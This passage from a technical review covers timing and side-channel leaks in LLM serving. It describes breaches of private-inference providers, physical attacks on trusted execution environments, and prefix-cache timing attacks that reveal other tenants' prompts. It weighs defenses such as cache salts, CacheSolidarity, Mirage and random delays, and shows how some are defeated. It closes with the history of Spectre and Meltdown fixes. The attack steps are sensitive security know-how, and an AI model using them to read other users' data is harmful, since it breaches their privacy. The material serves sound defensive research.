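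According to Hess and colleagues, the operator of a protected SEV-SNP machine can also pause it from outside after each instruction and see which parts of the cache it used. WhatsApp's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, looks up pieces of text in a table. The method for placing entries in the table is public and uses no secret key, so the memory locations the tokenizer reads can reveal the tokens. Hess and colleagues didn't try the attack, which might slow the machine noticeably. To prevent it, they suggested randomizing the table's layout for every message or running the tokenizer on the user's phone.

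Chip makers don't promise to prevent all such leaks. According to the same review, AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes "active DRAM tampering, fault injection, or physical side channels". Hess and colleagues also warn that these systems are particularly sensitive to software that leaks through timing. NVIDIA's confidential mode is harder to judge because it has little public documentation. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how this hampered its author's attempts to reverse-engineer the system. Anthropic's paper with Irregular has a section on the main threats to confidential inference, but says it isn't a comprehensive security review.

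In November 2026, OpenAI said that it was testing private inference (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Several smaller providers already sell it, and their recent problems show that attackers often don't need a timing channel. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which serves models only from trusted execution environments. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

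At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware protection worked but the software inside it was vulnerable. An administrative function in SGLang could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set a password for it. In early November an attacker reached the function through another flaw and ran malicious code inside the protected environment. The company teemoon, which reviews NEAR AI's software, had pointed out the missing password in August but did not find the other two flaws the attacker needed.

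A third service, Venice, claims to encrypt conversations end to end. But the key that determines who can read the answer travels outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it with every request. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had examined this code and missed the problem. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services.

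Such break-ins also matter for covert channels, because an attacker who gets malicious code into the protected environment still has to get the data out. If the operator has blocked the environment's network connections, the code may still be able to send the data through a shared GPU or shared memory.

### Attacks with physical access

Attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. Hess and colleagues cite cheap attacks on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 server processors, in which an attacker disturbs the voltage at the right moment. On Zen 3, researchers extracted signing keys this way, including keys for future firmware versions, so updating the firmware doesn't restore security. Someone with such a key can forge statements about which software is running. The reviewers recommended Zen 4 or later, because nobody had published a similar attack on it.

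In October 2025, two months after the final version of that review, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on newer machines. An attacker with physical access and administrator rights inserts a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory. The parts cost less than $1,000. The same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so the attacker can recognize repeated values even though the device can't decrypt them. The researchers used this to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine. With that key, they could make an unprotected machine, including one with an NVIDIA GPU, pass as a protected one.

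A customer can't see whether someone has tampered with a machine, so a certificate that relies on attestation also has to cover who can enter the data center. Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures with tamper-evident seals and a record of every authorized processor. Meta now publishes the identity of each processor it authorizes, which lets outsiders check the list for processors whose keys are known to be stolen, but the list doesn't prove that nobody has opened a machine.

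### Timing leaks in published reviews

Two published reviews of large private AI services mention leaks through timing, memory access or message size. In the second, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) of the security company NCC Group examined Google's Private AI Compute, which lets phones run AI tasks on Google's servers. The table shows how the reviewers rated each leak and what happened to it.

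| Service | Leak | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Tokenizer's memory accesses can reveal text | Informational | Unresolved, though Meta stopped programs from sharing a processor core at the same moment |
| WhatsApp | Size of the model's output is visible | Low | Unresolved; Meta considers an attack difficult and its yield small |
| WhatsApp | Protection against Spectre, a flaw in processors' speculative execution, was off | Informational | Resolved |
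| WhatsApp | Two encryption libraries had known flaws, including timing leaks | Informational | Meta updated one and kept the other because the new version was much slower |
| Google | Timing can link a user to a request | Medium | Google was working on a fix |
| Google | Message sizes reveal the length of requests and answers | Not rated | Reviewers suggested padding for sensitive uses |

The severity ratings indicate how urgent a problem is, not whether a leak exists. Trail of Bits' summary page, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists eight of the 28 findings as high severity, and none is a timing leak. An "informational" rating means the issue poses no immediate risk. A provider can reasonably fix a stolen-key problem before a tokenizer leak that nobody has exploited. But it can't claim that no timing leak exists while the tokenizer finding is unresolved.

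The timing problem at Google could reveal who sent a request, but not what it contained. A phone first gets a signed token from one Google server, then contacts the AI service through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. The token doesn't identify the user to the AI service. But someone at Google who could see both servers might notice that a particular phone fetched a token just before a request arrived. If nobody else was using the service then, the match would be certain. An unusual habit, such as regularly uploading large documents, would also make a user easier to recognize over time.

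Google called the risk theoretical and replied that the many other users add enough noise to prevent such matches. Anderson and colleagues largely agreed and rated the attack hard to exploit. They still called timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider might try the attack with little chance of detection. The amount of noise depends on how busy the service is, so this defense wouldn't satisfy a definition that has to hold for every workload.

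Neither team tried to rule out other timing leaks. Hess and colleagues didn't carry out cache attacks or analyze physical side channels. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on Google's system, but their scope excluded the AMD platform that protects several of its servers. They concluded that user data is well protected from outsiders and rogue employees "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it.

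## Choosing a fix and counting its cost

A provider whose engine shares a prefix cache among unrelated customers has four ways to stop the leak. It can give each trust domain its own cache entries, share only text that looks harmless, delay responses so that cache hits look like misses, or keep all the time saved by hits for itself. Separate entries are simple to build and certify, but they prevent reuse between customers, a loss that most recent research tries to avoid. None of the four hides anything from someone watching the network; that requires the packet padding described earlier.

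### Separating customers with a cache salt

Because vLLM chains its block hashes, a different salt changes all of a prompt's cache keys, so a probe sent without the original salt always misses. There is then no cache speedup to hide, either in the response to the probe or in the wait for requests queued behind it. Tenants with different salts still compete for memory and for space in each processing step.

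The gateway should set the salt, because a client that can send another customer's salt can share that customer's entries. Every caching layer also has to use it. Some systems keep a second store of KV blocks behind the engine. Sun and Xiao cite a 2026 paper, *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, in which such a store left the salt out of its keys and a probe's latency still revealed hits.

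Commercial providers separate entries by default, but at different boundaries. OpenAI separates them by organization. According to *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), Azure OpenAI separates them by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account, and Google's Vertex AI by project for the caches that customers create themselves. Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organization to the workspace. vLLM's developers added the optional salt after a public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-46570, described the timing leak. Sun and Xiao report that vLLM's developers and Fireworks, a commercial provider, both give timing attacks as the reason for separating entries.

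These boundaries don't help the customers of a relay that sends everyone's requests through one account. Sun and Xiao cite two 2026 papers as evidence for such relays: *KeyPooling*, by Sun, Xiao and colleagues, and *CacheProbe*, by Fahey.

Sun and Xiao recommend that the provider accept an isolation key from whoever knows where the boundary lies, and use it as the salt. A relay would send a different key for each of its customers, and a company could do the same for teams or sessions. vLLM's salt already works this way. However, the provider can't check whether a relay sends the right keys, so it can only vouch that requests with different keys are kept separate.

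### What a salt costs

A salted engine has to recompute text that another customer has already paid to process. Yan and Zhang give a formula for the lost capacity. Let *h* be the share of requests that lose a hit on another tenant's text, *p* the GPU time it takes to recompute the shared prefix, and *w* the average GPU time per request with sharing. Then

capacity with sharing ÷ capacity with salts = 1 + *hp*/*w*.

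Suppose 30% of requests lose a cache hit on 1,024 tokens, which take 68 ms to recompute on an L40S, and the average request needs 200 ms. The ratio of compute with the fix to compute without it is 1 + 0.3 × 68/200, or about 1.10, so the provider needs 10% more GPUs for the same traffic. In Yan and Zhang's test, where many tenants used the same prefix, the ratio was about 1.6.

Customers may not notice the extra work from separate caches until the machine is near capacity. With 64 tenants sharing one prefix at 8 requests per second, separate caches raised the time to first token only from 86 to 88 ms. At 16 requests per second, they raised it from 542 to 1,858 ms because requests were queuing.

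The amount of cache reuse lost by separating users depends on what customers send. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported reuse between users of 9% in one set of conversations, 25% in another and 63% in a collection of task prompts. Separating users raised the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

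Separate entries also use more memory. For the 32-layer model in the earlier example, a 2,000-token system prompt fills 125 blocks of 2 MiB, or 250 MiB. If 100 trust domains use the same prompt, their copies need about 24 GiB, half the memory of an L40S. The engine will evict some of these copies, and the domains that own them will then lose cache hits on their own text as well.

These comparisons all start from a cache that everyone shares. A provider that already separates organizations has already lost most of the cache reuse counted here. If it adds finer boundaries, it loses only the reuse between the new domains within each organization.

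### Sharing only some text

Much of the text that customers have in common is harmless, such as a published template or a popular app's instructions. A provider could share those blocks and isolate the rest if it could tell them apart.

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, decides which cache blocks users can share based on their content. It treats every new block as private until a classifier clears it. Fixed patterns catch details such as phone numbers and email addresses, a small language model checks for less obvious personal details, and the large model classifies uncertain cases. These checks run in the background, so requests don't wait for them. A monitor also tracks how users access shared blocks and makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of fully separate caches.

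CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks which users reuse which cached blocks and ignores the blocks' content. Each block records its owner and has a flag, initially off. When a user's prompt matches another user's blocks, the engine serves the hit as usual but flags the last block the two prompts share. From then on, reuse stops at that block for anyone who doesn't own the block that follows it. Many users can therefore share a common opening, while the names and details after it become private.

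Pennas and colleagues report that CacheSolidarity gives up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. They built their workloads from real prompts with the private details swapped. In one workload, no user repeated any of their own earlier prompts, so separate caches got no hits. On average over five workloads, CacheSolidarity came within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing.

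Pennas and colleagues also found that CacheSolidarity protects 96% of prompts with private details and SafeKV protects 97%. SafeKV missed indirect clues such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". In the speed tests, its small model took 2.6 seconds per check on average, and other users couldn't reuse a block until the check finished. SafeKV's code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from the paper. In most tests they ran its classifier on the same GPU as the main model, but SafeKV did almost as well as CacheSolidarity when the classifier had its own GPU.

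The 96% applies to an attacker who has to guess. CacheSolidarity flags a block only after the first reuse, so an attacker whose first guess is correct gets an ordinary cache hit. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge this, and their noninterference theorem excludes both this case and secrets in a prompt's first block. They estimate that a guessing model would get the secret right on its first try in about 3% of prompts. But someone who has a copy of a contract and wants to know whether a rival has sent it doesn't need to guess, and will succeed on the first try.

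Sun and Xiao confirmed this on the published code. They detected the first hit between users with an advantage of about 0.98 by timing requests queued behind the probe. They also found that the flags themselves leak information. Under CacheSolidarity's rules, an attacker could cache a candidate text followed by a long filler. If the victim then sends the same text with a different ending, the engine flags the last shared block. When the attacker's second account sends the text and filler again, the engine has to recompute the filler if the victim sent the text and reuses everything otherwise, a difference the attacker can measure. In tests, attackers read the flags with advantages of 0.97 to 0.98, both from the probe's own timing and from requests queued behind it.

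CacheSolidarity's design also includes a switch that turns the isolation off when hits and misses take similar times, for instance under heavy load. The published code lacks this switch, so Sun and Xiao left the isolation on throughout. Their results on busy engines suggest that the switch would be unsafe, because it compares only times to first token, and the queue behind a probe can still reveal a hit when those times no longer do.

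Even a perfect classifier wouldn't remove the problem, because the use of a public text can itself be private. In Sun and Xiao's retrieval test, all the passages came from Wikipedia, yet knowing which one the system had fetched revealed what the victim was asking about. A provider can reduce this leak by preloading a published template and keeping it in the cache permanently, so that a probe for it hits whether or not anyone has used it. But the victim's own request still finishes sooner when it uses the template, and a tenant queued behind it at the right moment could notice.

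### Delaying the response to a hit

An alternative is to keep the cache fully shared and delay the response to a cache hit until a miss would have finished. Gu and colleagues, who audited commercial services for shared caches, proposed this in 2025 and noted that the provider still gains because cached prompts use less GPU time. The requests behind the hit receive the GPU time it saves. Even if the probe's own response looked like a miss in every way, this wouldn't weaken Sun and Xiao's attack, which never uses that response.

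Yan and Zhang's Mirage is the most developed defense of this type. It delays responses at the gateway while the GPU moves on to other work, and only when someone seems to be probing. It counts how many different continuations a user has tried for each sensitive prefix. The first passes at normal speed. A second soon afterwards puts the prefix into lockdown, and the gateway then holds every response under that prefix until a target time near the slow end of recent misses. Later tokens are delayed by the same amount as the first.

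In the Mirage paper's tests, a reimplementation of the token-guessing attack by Song and colleagues succeeded for 92.4% of targets on an undefended 14-billion-parameter model and for 0.2% with Mirage. On an 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary user's first request took 150 ms, about the same as without a defense, while requests during an attack took 418 ms. With 64 tenants sharing one prefix at 16 requests per second, Mirage took 611 ms, compared with 1,858 ms for separate caches.

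The claimed bound concerns δ, the total variation distance between the streams an attacker sees after a hit and after a miss during lockdown. If the target is the *q*-th quantile of miss times, then

δ ≤ (1 − *q*) + estimation error + probability that a hit is slower than the target.

Yan and Zhang use *q* = 0.97, so fast hits and 97% of misses leave at the target time, and only the slowest 3% of misses stand out. The other two terms depend on the machine and its load, so someone has to measure them.

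Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from a test with a trained classifier, and calculate that an attacker would need about 17 probes for each bit of the secret. The classifier's AUC, which measures how often it ranks a hit above a miss, was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They computed δ as 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, but that formula is meant for accuracy, not AUC. A stronger classifier that also saw the gaps between later tokens scored between 0.56 and 0.63 on the largest model, which gives a δ of 0.12 to 0.26 by the same formula. Some of this may be chance, because they count scores below 0.5 as if they were above it. They acknowledge that any such test gives only a lower limit on δ, so a certifier can't use 0.06 as a guarantee.

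The bound also doesn't cover the free first attempt. Allowing one is reasonable against someone reconstructing an unknown prompt, who needs many guesses, but it leaves no protection against someone who tests a single complete document. Each authenticated user has a separate count, so an attacker with ten accounts would presumably get ten free attempts. A provider can set the allowance to zero, but then every request under a sensitive prefix takes about 417 ms, including an honest user's first.

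The count also decays over time, so Yan and Zhang considered an attacker who waits between guesses. When they reset the count before each guess and kept the victim's text in the cache throughout, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. They argue that other traffic would evict the text during such long waits. This argument is weaker for a provider that promises to keep cached text for a fixed time.

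Finally, Mirage leaves the engine's scheduler unchanged. When it delays a hit at the gateway, the requests queued behind that hit still start early, which is the condition Sun and Xiao's attack needs. An attacker could use unrelated text in those requests, so Mirage would have no reason to delay them. This implies that the queue would reveal hits that Mirage hides. The inference follows directly from how the system works, but neither paper tests it. Yan and Zhang examined the probe's own stream and the order in which several probes under the same prefix return, and Sun and Xiao didn't run Mirage.

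### Adding random delays to every answer

A provider could add a random delay to every response, including those queued behind a hit. One proposal, KVGov, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. In the proposal's own simulation, where a hit takes 5 ms and a miss takes 50 ms, the noise stops a timing attack modeled on PromptPeek. But an attacker with several requests in the queue can average out the noise.

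To see how much noise is necessary, suppose the attacker has *k* requests finishing in the step before the probe's and *k* in the step after it. A miss delays the second group by *s* relative to the first. Each response also gets an independent random delay with standard deviation σ. The average delay of a group of *k* then has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*, and the difference between the two groups' averages has one of σ√(2/*k*). The attacker guesses "cached" if the measured difference is closer to what a hit would produce. Ignoring the engine's own noise, the advantage of this rule is

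2Φ(*s* / (2σ√(2/*k*))) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For an advantage of 0.1, Φ must be 0.55, which means *x* ≈ 0.126. Solving for σ gives

σ = *s*√(*k*/2) / (2 × 0.126).

With eight requests on each side, √(*k*/2) is 2, so σ is about eight times the shift. For the 68 ms shift of a 1,024-token hit, σ is about 0.54 seconds. With 32 requests on each side, it would be twice as much. No response can leave before it is ready, so a Gaussian delay with a σ of 0.54 seconds needs an average of more than a second. Customers would wait that much longer, on average, for every request to hide a saving of 68 ms.

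Exponentially distributed delays, which are often short and occasionally very long, do even worse. Because the attacker can compare the earliest response in each group, the average delay has to be 38 times the shift, or about 2.6 seconds. When Sun and Xiao added such delays to their recorded measurements, the advantage of an attacker who only averaged the responses fell to 0.1 once the mean delay reached 9 to 16 times the shift. KVGov's 20 ms of noise left the advantage at 0.99 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more on an idle engine, and at 0.67 for a 256-token hit, which shifts the queue by only 10 ms.

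The calculation assumes that each response is delayed independently. Nobody has worked out the limit for some patterns of correlated delays, such as one that shifts all later responses by the same amount. Releasing responses only at fixed intervals doesn't help, because an attacker who knows the length of a step can time a request to finish just before a release point on a hit and just after it on a miss.

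### Why a visible benefit is a signal

These failures share a cause. A tenant benefits from someone else's cached text only through something the tenant can observe, such as a faster answer or a lower bill. An attacker is also a tenant and can observe the same things.

Sun and Xiao turn this into a theorem. Suppose a tenant, Bob, sends a template that *k* other accounts also use, on a system whose one-shot advantage is at most ε. Bob is an ordinary account within the rate budget, so by the definition of security, replacing the template in one other account's requests with fresh random text changes the probability of anything he observes by at most ε. Repeating this for all *k* accounts, one at a time, changes that probability by at most *k*ε. Nobody else then uses Bob's template, so what he observes with sharing is within *k*ε of what he would observe without it.

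Suppose Bob's answers take between 100 and 400 ms depending on whether he gets a hit, five other accounts use the template, and ε is 0.01. Sharing can then shorten his average wait by at most

300 ms × 5 × 0.01 = 15 ms.

If ε is zero, he gains nothing, however the provider hides its hits. The theorem assumes the other accounts meet the victim conditions described earlier, and covers only tenants within the rate budget. Whether a provider could safely give the benefit to larger customers is an open question.

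With 100 other accounts, the limit in this example reaches the full 300 ms and rules nothing out, so text that very many customers use could in principle be shared. One idea from file storage is to share a text only after a secret, randomly chosen number of accounts have sent it. A single probe then reveals little, because one more sender rarely triggers sharing. If the number can take 20 values, the attacker's advantage is about one in 20. But an attacker with enough accounts can trigger sharing by sending the text from all of them, and if the attacker also knows when the victim will send it, the queue reveals the victim's own hit.

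### Keeping the saving inside the provider

If no tenant may benefit, the provider can still keep the saved GPU time. Older work on timing channels developed several ways to do this. In predictive mitigation, from 2010, a system releases each result at a time predicted from public information. Information leaks only when a prediction fails because the result isn't ready in time, and the system then slows its future schedule. For a single secret, an attacker's advantage is at most the probability of a failed prediction in the hit world plus that in the miss world.

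Sun and Xiao applied predictive mitigation to their recordings, using the best possible predictor, one built with knowledge of the attack. On an idle engine, it kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for 1,024- and 4,096-token secrets, and answers came 10 to 12 ms later than with salts. Under load, it met that limit in only two of eight settings, where answers came more than half a second later. A provider using this fix would get slower service from a shared cache than from separate ones.

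StopWatch, a cloud system from the 2010s, runs several copies of a program on different machines and releases each output at the median of the copies' output times. An attacker sharing a machine with one copy can't move the median much. However, running real copies of a language model would use far more compute than the cache saves.

Sun and Xiao combine these ideas in a design that leaks nothing in theory. The provider runs a replica of the scheduler alongside the real engine. The replica does the scheduler's bookkeeping but not the model's computation, and it treats every cache hit on another tenant's text as a miss. Suppose a 3,000-token prompt arrives at an idle engine with a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, and another tenant has already cached the prompt's first 1,024 tokens.

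1. The replica plans two steps, one of 2,048 tokens and one of 952, and assigns each a fixed duration based on its size.
2. The engine runs the first step but computes only the 1,024 tokens that aren't cached. It finishes early and waits until the replica's step ends.
3. The engine runs the second step and again waits for the replica.
4. The provider releases the first output token, the usage record and the bill when the replica says so, and charges for a miss.

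The replica receives prompt lengths, arrival times and each tenant's cache hits on its own text, but no information about matches between tenants. So its schedule is the same whether or not the victim's text is in the cache.

The proof assumes that every real step finishes within its assigned time and that releases are exact. The wording of an answer must not depend on what else is in the batch, which requires the batch-invariant kernels described earlier. The engine must also keep every block the replica would keep, handle errors at the replica's times and serve victims that meet the usual conditions. The proof covers a single engine, and Sun and Xiao haven't extended it to several.

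Exact timing was difficult even in a small experiment, which ran a model's matrix multiplications on an L40S GPU and released each step's result at a deadline set by a table of durations plus a safety margin. With no margin, the advantage was 0.98, because the GPU ran faster after the idle time left by a hit and so missed fewer deadlines. A 2% margin reduced the advantage to 0.55, and a 5% margin left no detectable advantage. When the experiment was repeated, margins of 3%, 5% and 7% still gave advantages between 0.19 and 0.57, although no result was late. The overshoot of the timer that triggered the releases varied by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU had been idle.

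### The price of waiting

The replica's waiting time reduces capacity even when there are no cache hits. If the engine paused only after real hits, the pauses would reveal them, so it has to pad every step that includes text another tenant could have cached.

The necessary padding depends on how precisely the provider knows how long the skipped work would have taken. Call this uncertainty *u*, as a fraction of a full step. Sun and Xiao prove that, with a full queue, a system that never leaks must on average delay answers by at least *u* for each step that might hold a hit. If every step might hold one, the pauses use up the time saved by a hit after

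time saved ÷ *u*.

For a 1,024-token hit that saves 68 ms, an uncertainty of 0.13% gives 0.068/0.0013, or about 52 seconds, while 16% gives less than half a second. Both uncertainties come from measurements, the 0.13% using a detailed table of step durations and the 16% using a simple formula for predicting the time to first token. The 0.13% figure is probably too optimistic because it leaves out the effect of idle time.

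The theorem has exceptions. A provider with an exact model of its hardware would have less overhead, and so might one whose engine repeatedly runs steps of the same size and can learn how long they take. The theorem also doesn't cover schedulers that reorder requests.

More frequent hits leave the GPU idle more often but don't shorten customers' waits. The provider can use the idle time to save electricity or to do work of its own that never delays a customer. The provider also has to lock the GPU's clock speed so that idling doesn't make later steps faster. Customers get the same service as with salts, but slower because of the padding, so a provider short of GPUs is better off with salts. The replica makes sense only where energy costs more than capacity, and nobody has yet built one for a complete serving engine.

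### Which fix suits which need

Sun and Xiao recommend one salt per trust domain. They advise providers that want to share more widely to offer this as an option and state the leak, rather than claim that a defense hides the hits. The table applies this advice to common situations and adds situations where none of the four approaches is enough.

| Need | Fix | Cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
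| Keep separate customers' prompts from each other | Salt per account | Reuse between accounts | Overall load, and the length of answers that the customer hasn't fixed |
| Protect people who share a relay's or an app's account | Salt from a key that the relay or app sends for each person | Reuse between those people | Everything between people who get the same key by mistake |
| Fast shared prompts for colleagues who may see each other's work | One salt for the whole team | None beyond the reuse with outsiders | Cached text, within the team |
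| Reuse of public templates, where it doesn't matter who knows that someone uses them | Opt-in sharing of those templates only | Reviewing what goes into the shared cache | Whether someone recently used a template |
| Slow down prompt reconstruction on a shared cache until salts are in place | Delays during suspected attacks, as in Mirage | About 270 ms per delayed request in one test | Whether a known text is cached, on the first attempt and probably through the queue |
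| No leak through the cache, with energy savings for the provider | Scheduler replica on a single engine | Padding, batch-invariant kernels and locked clock speeds | Nothing if all conditions hold, though tiny timer errors broke one test |
| Hide a customer's load, or stop a planted program from signaling through it | A separate machine, or a fixed share of one | Most of the benefit of sharing hardware | Network traffic, and any hardware the machines still share |

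## Judging partial fixes by the record of Spectre and Meltdown

Most fixes that keep a prefix cache shared hide one sign of a cache hit but leave what causes that sign in place. Anyone who certifies such a fix has to judge how long it will last. Processor makers have faced the same question since January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that steal data from memory through the processor's cache. Researchers were still breaking fixes for these attacks in September 2026.

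### How discarded work leaves a trace

A program's next step often depends on a value that can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. In speculative execution, the processor uses this wait to predict the next step and run ahead. It keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise, it discards them and restores its registers. The discarded results never reach the program, so designers assumed that wrong predictions had no effect on security.

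Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that they do. Their example is two lines of a victim's code, which check that a position x lies inside a list before using it:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose a secret byte with the value 83 is stored beyond the end of array1. The attacker wants to read it, can choose x, and shares the memory that holds array2.

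1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of x, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker removes array1_size and array2 from the cache, then supplies an x so large that array1[x] is the secret byte.
3. While the processor waits for array1_size, it runs the second line. It reads 83 and loads the entry of array2 at position 83 × 256 = 21,248 into the cache.
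4. The value of array1_size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards y, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 possible positions in array2. Only the read at 21,248 is fast, so the secret is 83.

The victim's code checks x every time, so it contains no error. Yet it briefly acts as the sender in a covert channel without its author's cooperation. The attacker can read the rest of the victim's memory by repeating the steps with other values of x.

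### Why Meltdown was easier to repair

Meltdown exploits a flaw that Kocher and colleagues describe as specific to Intel processors. According to *PerSpectron* (2026), the processor checks permissions late, and a forbidden read causes an error only when the instruction commits. Until then, later instructions can use the forbidden value and leave traces of it in the cache. An ordinary program could use these traces to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

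A software patch called KAISER removes nearly all kernel memory from the address map that ordinary programs use, so speculative reads can't reach the removed memory. Switching between maps takes time, but the patch works without detecting attacks or hiding their traces. Chip makers could correct the late permission check in new designs.

Spectre works even when the victim's program reads only memory that it is allowed to read and the predictor does what its designers intended. The KAISER patch doesn't stop it. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated the attack on processors from Intel, AMD and several makers of phone chips. They expected makeshift fixes for particular processors, but wrote that sound ones would require new processor designs and instruction sets that specify what a processor may leak. Researchers now call such specifications hardware-software contracts.

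### Retpoline and Retbleed

Most later fixes and failures concern a second form of the attack, Spectre v2. It exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up while running. The processor remembers past destinations and uses them to predict the next one. An attacker can train this predictor from its own program, so that the processor speculatively jumps to a piece of the victim's code that leaks data.

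Google first considered turning off the processor features involved, but saw "considerable slowdowns for many applications", according to ITPro Today. One of its engineers then devised a software fix that slowed programs less, which he describes in Turner, *Retpoline*. The fix replaces each indirect branch with a function return. When a program calls a function, the processor records the return address on a small internal stack, which it uses to predict where the return will go. Retpoline makes a call whose recorded address leads to a harmless loop, then overwrites the return address in memory with the branch's real destination. The processor speculatively runs the loop until it has read the real destination.

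This loses the time that a correct prediction would save. According to cyber.wtf's *In debt to Retpoline* (2018), the penalty generally grows with the time the processor needs to find the destination.

Retpoline is safe only if returns have their own predictor and the processor gives it priority. Turner states this condition, and Intel's *Retpoline* also says the method relies on specific knowledge of the hardware. Early on, a Hacker News commenter was alarmed by a passage, apparently from Intel's white paper, saying that returns on Skylake and later processors might use the indirect-branch predictor when the return stack was empty. *ret2spec* (2018) then showed that attackers could exploit the return stack itself to steal data from other programs, although operating systems' existing countermeasures could stop that attack.

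Wikner and Razavi (2022), at ETH Zurich, broke retpoline in *RETBLEED*. They made returns behave like indirect branches on fully patched machines and read kernel memory. On Intel processors, they had to find long chains of function calls that emptied the return stack. On AMD processors, they could exploit every return, as Wikner explained in Dark Reading's *Researchers Devise New Speculative Execution Attacks Against Some Intel, AMD CPUs*.

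Linux developers changed 68 files in response. According to SecurityWeek, Intel's fix selectively turns on IBRS, a hardware restriction on indirect branches, while AMD's sends the kernel's returns through a protected piece of code. Intel said Windows needed no update because it already used IBRS by default.

These repairs slowed processors considerably. Corbet (2022), in *Stuffing the return stack buffer*, describes a proposed fix for Intel processors that slows them less. It fills the return stack with harmless entries so that the stack doesn't run empty. This lowers the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio, which is a weaker guarantee than stopping speculation.

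### Keeping predictions apart

Newer processors have defenses meant to stop one program from training predictions for another. They keep ordinary programs' predictions separate from the kernel's and offer a barrier, IBPB, that deletes stored predictions when the machine switches between programs or virtual machines.

Researchers found flaws in both mechanisms. In 2022, they showed that ordinary programs could still influence the kernel's predictions through the history of recent branches. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, then found that faulty microcode, the processor's built-in software, caused the barrier to leave some return predictions in place on two Intel core designs. Vendors patched these flaws, and the common view was that separation would work if vendors implemented it correctly.

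*Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, May 2025) showed that even perfect separation isn't enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to train its own predictor. Linux lets any program install small filters, which Docker and Chrome use to restrict the requests a program can make to the kernel. The filters run inside the kernel, so the processor treats their branches as the kernel's own. An attacker can choose a filter whose branches produce a harmful prediction.

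Wiebing and Giuffrida also discovered that branches with fixed destinations could train predictions for indirect branches on several generations of Intel processors. Using this flaw, they found and read the administrator's password hash in 60 seconds on average. The flaw also broke the isolation between virtual machines, but in their tests the isolation between programs and the kernel held. They hadn't tested whether a virtual machine could use the flaw against its host. Intel later told them this was possible on some processors, and they confirmed it.

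Some processors were unaffected by these attacks because they don't speculatively execute the kernel's indirect branches at all, so an attacker has no speculation to redirect. Wiebing and Giuffrida found this by experiment on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 and on an older Intel design with IBRS. AMD's mechanism had been widely thought to work like Intel's newer one. Intel's documentation said that a protection built into recent chips should behave like an older setting, but the two behaved differently in tests.

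ETH Zurich disclosed another attack in the same month, Branch Privilege Injection. Here the separation fails because the processor updates its predictor with a delay, and if it enters the kernel during that delay, it can label a program's prediction as the kernel's. Xen Project's *Xen Security Notice 3 (CVE-2024-45332) Intel Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) says that no software fix is available. According to CyberInsider, the researchers did propose two alternatives to Intel's microcode update, but both rely on controls built into the processor. One disables indirect prediction in the kernel and reduced performance by as little as 1.7% in one benchmark. The other uses retpolines again, with a hardware setting that restricts how the processor predicts returns, and reduced performance by up to 8.3%.

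Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that the update's effect on standard benchmarks is within normal variation. The researchers behind the attack measured a slowdown of up to 2.7%. Fletch's *Branch Privilege Injection (CVE-2024-45332)* reports how fast the attack read memory on a Raptor Lake processor.

VMScape, a third attack from 2025, exploited a boundary that Linux didn't protect. A commenter on Hacker News explains that AMD's Zen processors can't distinguish a virtual machine's ordinary programs from the host's, so Linux has to delete predictions when it switches between them. Linux did this when switching between virtual machines or between processes, but a virtual machine runs in the same process as the host program that manages it, such as QEMU, so switching between those two didn't trigger the deletion. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a malicious virtual machine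 could read QEMU's memory, including disk encryption keys. According to SecurityWeek, the attack worked in the default configuration and took about 18 minutes to find and extract secret data. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives the typical performance overhead of adding the missing protection.

In August 2026, MIT researchers broke a defense that cleans the predictor just before the kernel uses it. An ordinary program can schedule a timer interrupt for the short gap between cleaning and use, and handling the interrupt refills the predictor with harmful entries (The Hacker News, 2026).

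The table gives the condition each defense depended on, how fast researchers read memory after breaking it, and the cost of the repair.

| Defense | Condition that failed | Leak rate | Repair and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Returns don't use the indirect-branch predictor | Wikner and Razavi: 219 bytes/s on Intel Coffee Lake, 3.9 kB/s on AMD Zen 2 | 14–39% by the researchers' estimate; up to 28% according to SecurityWeek |
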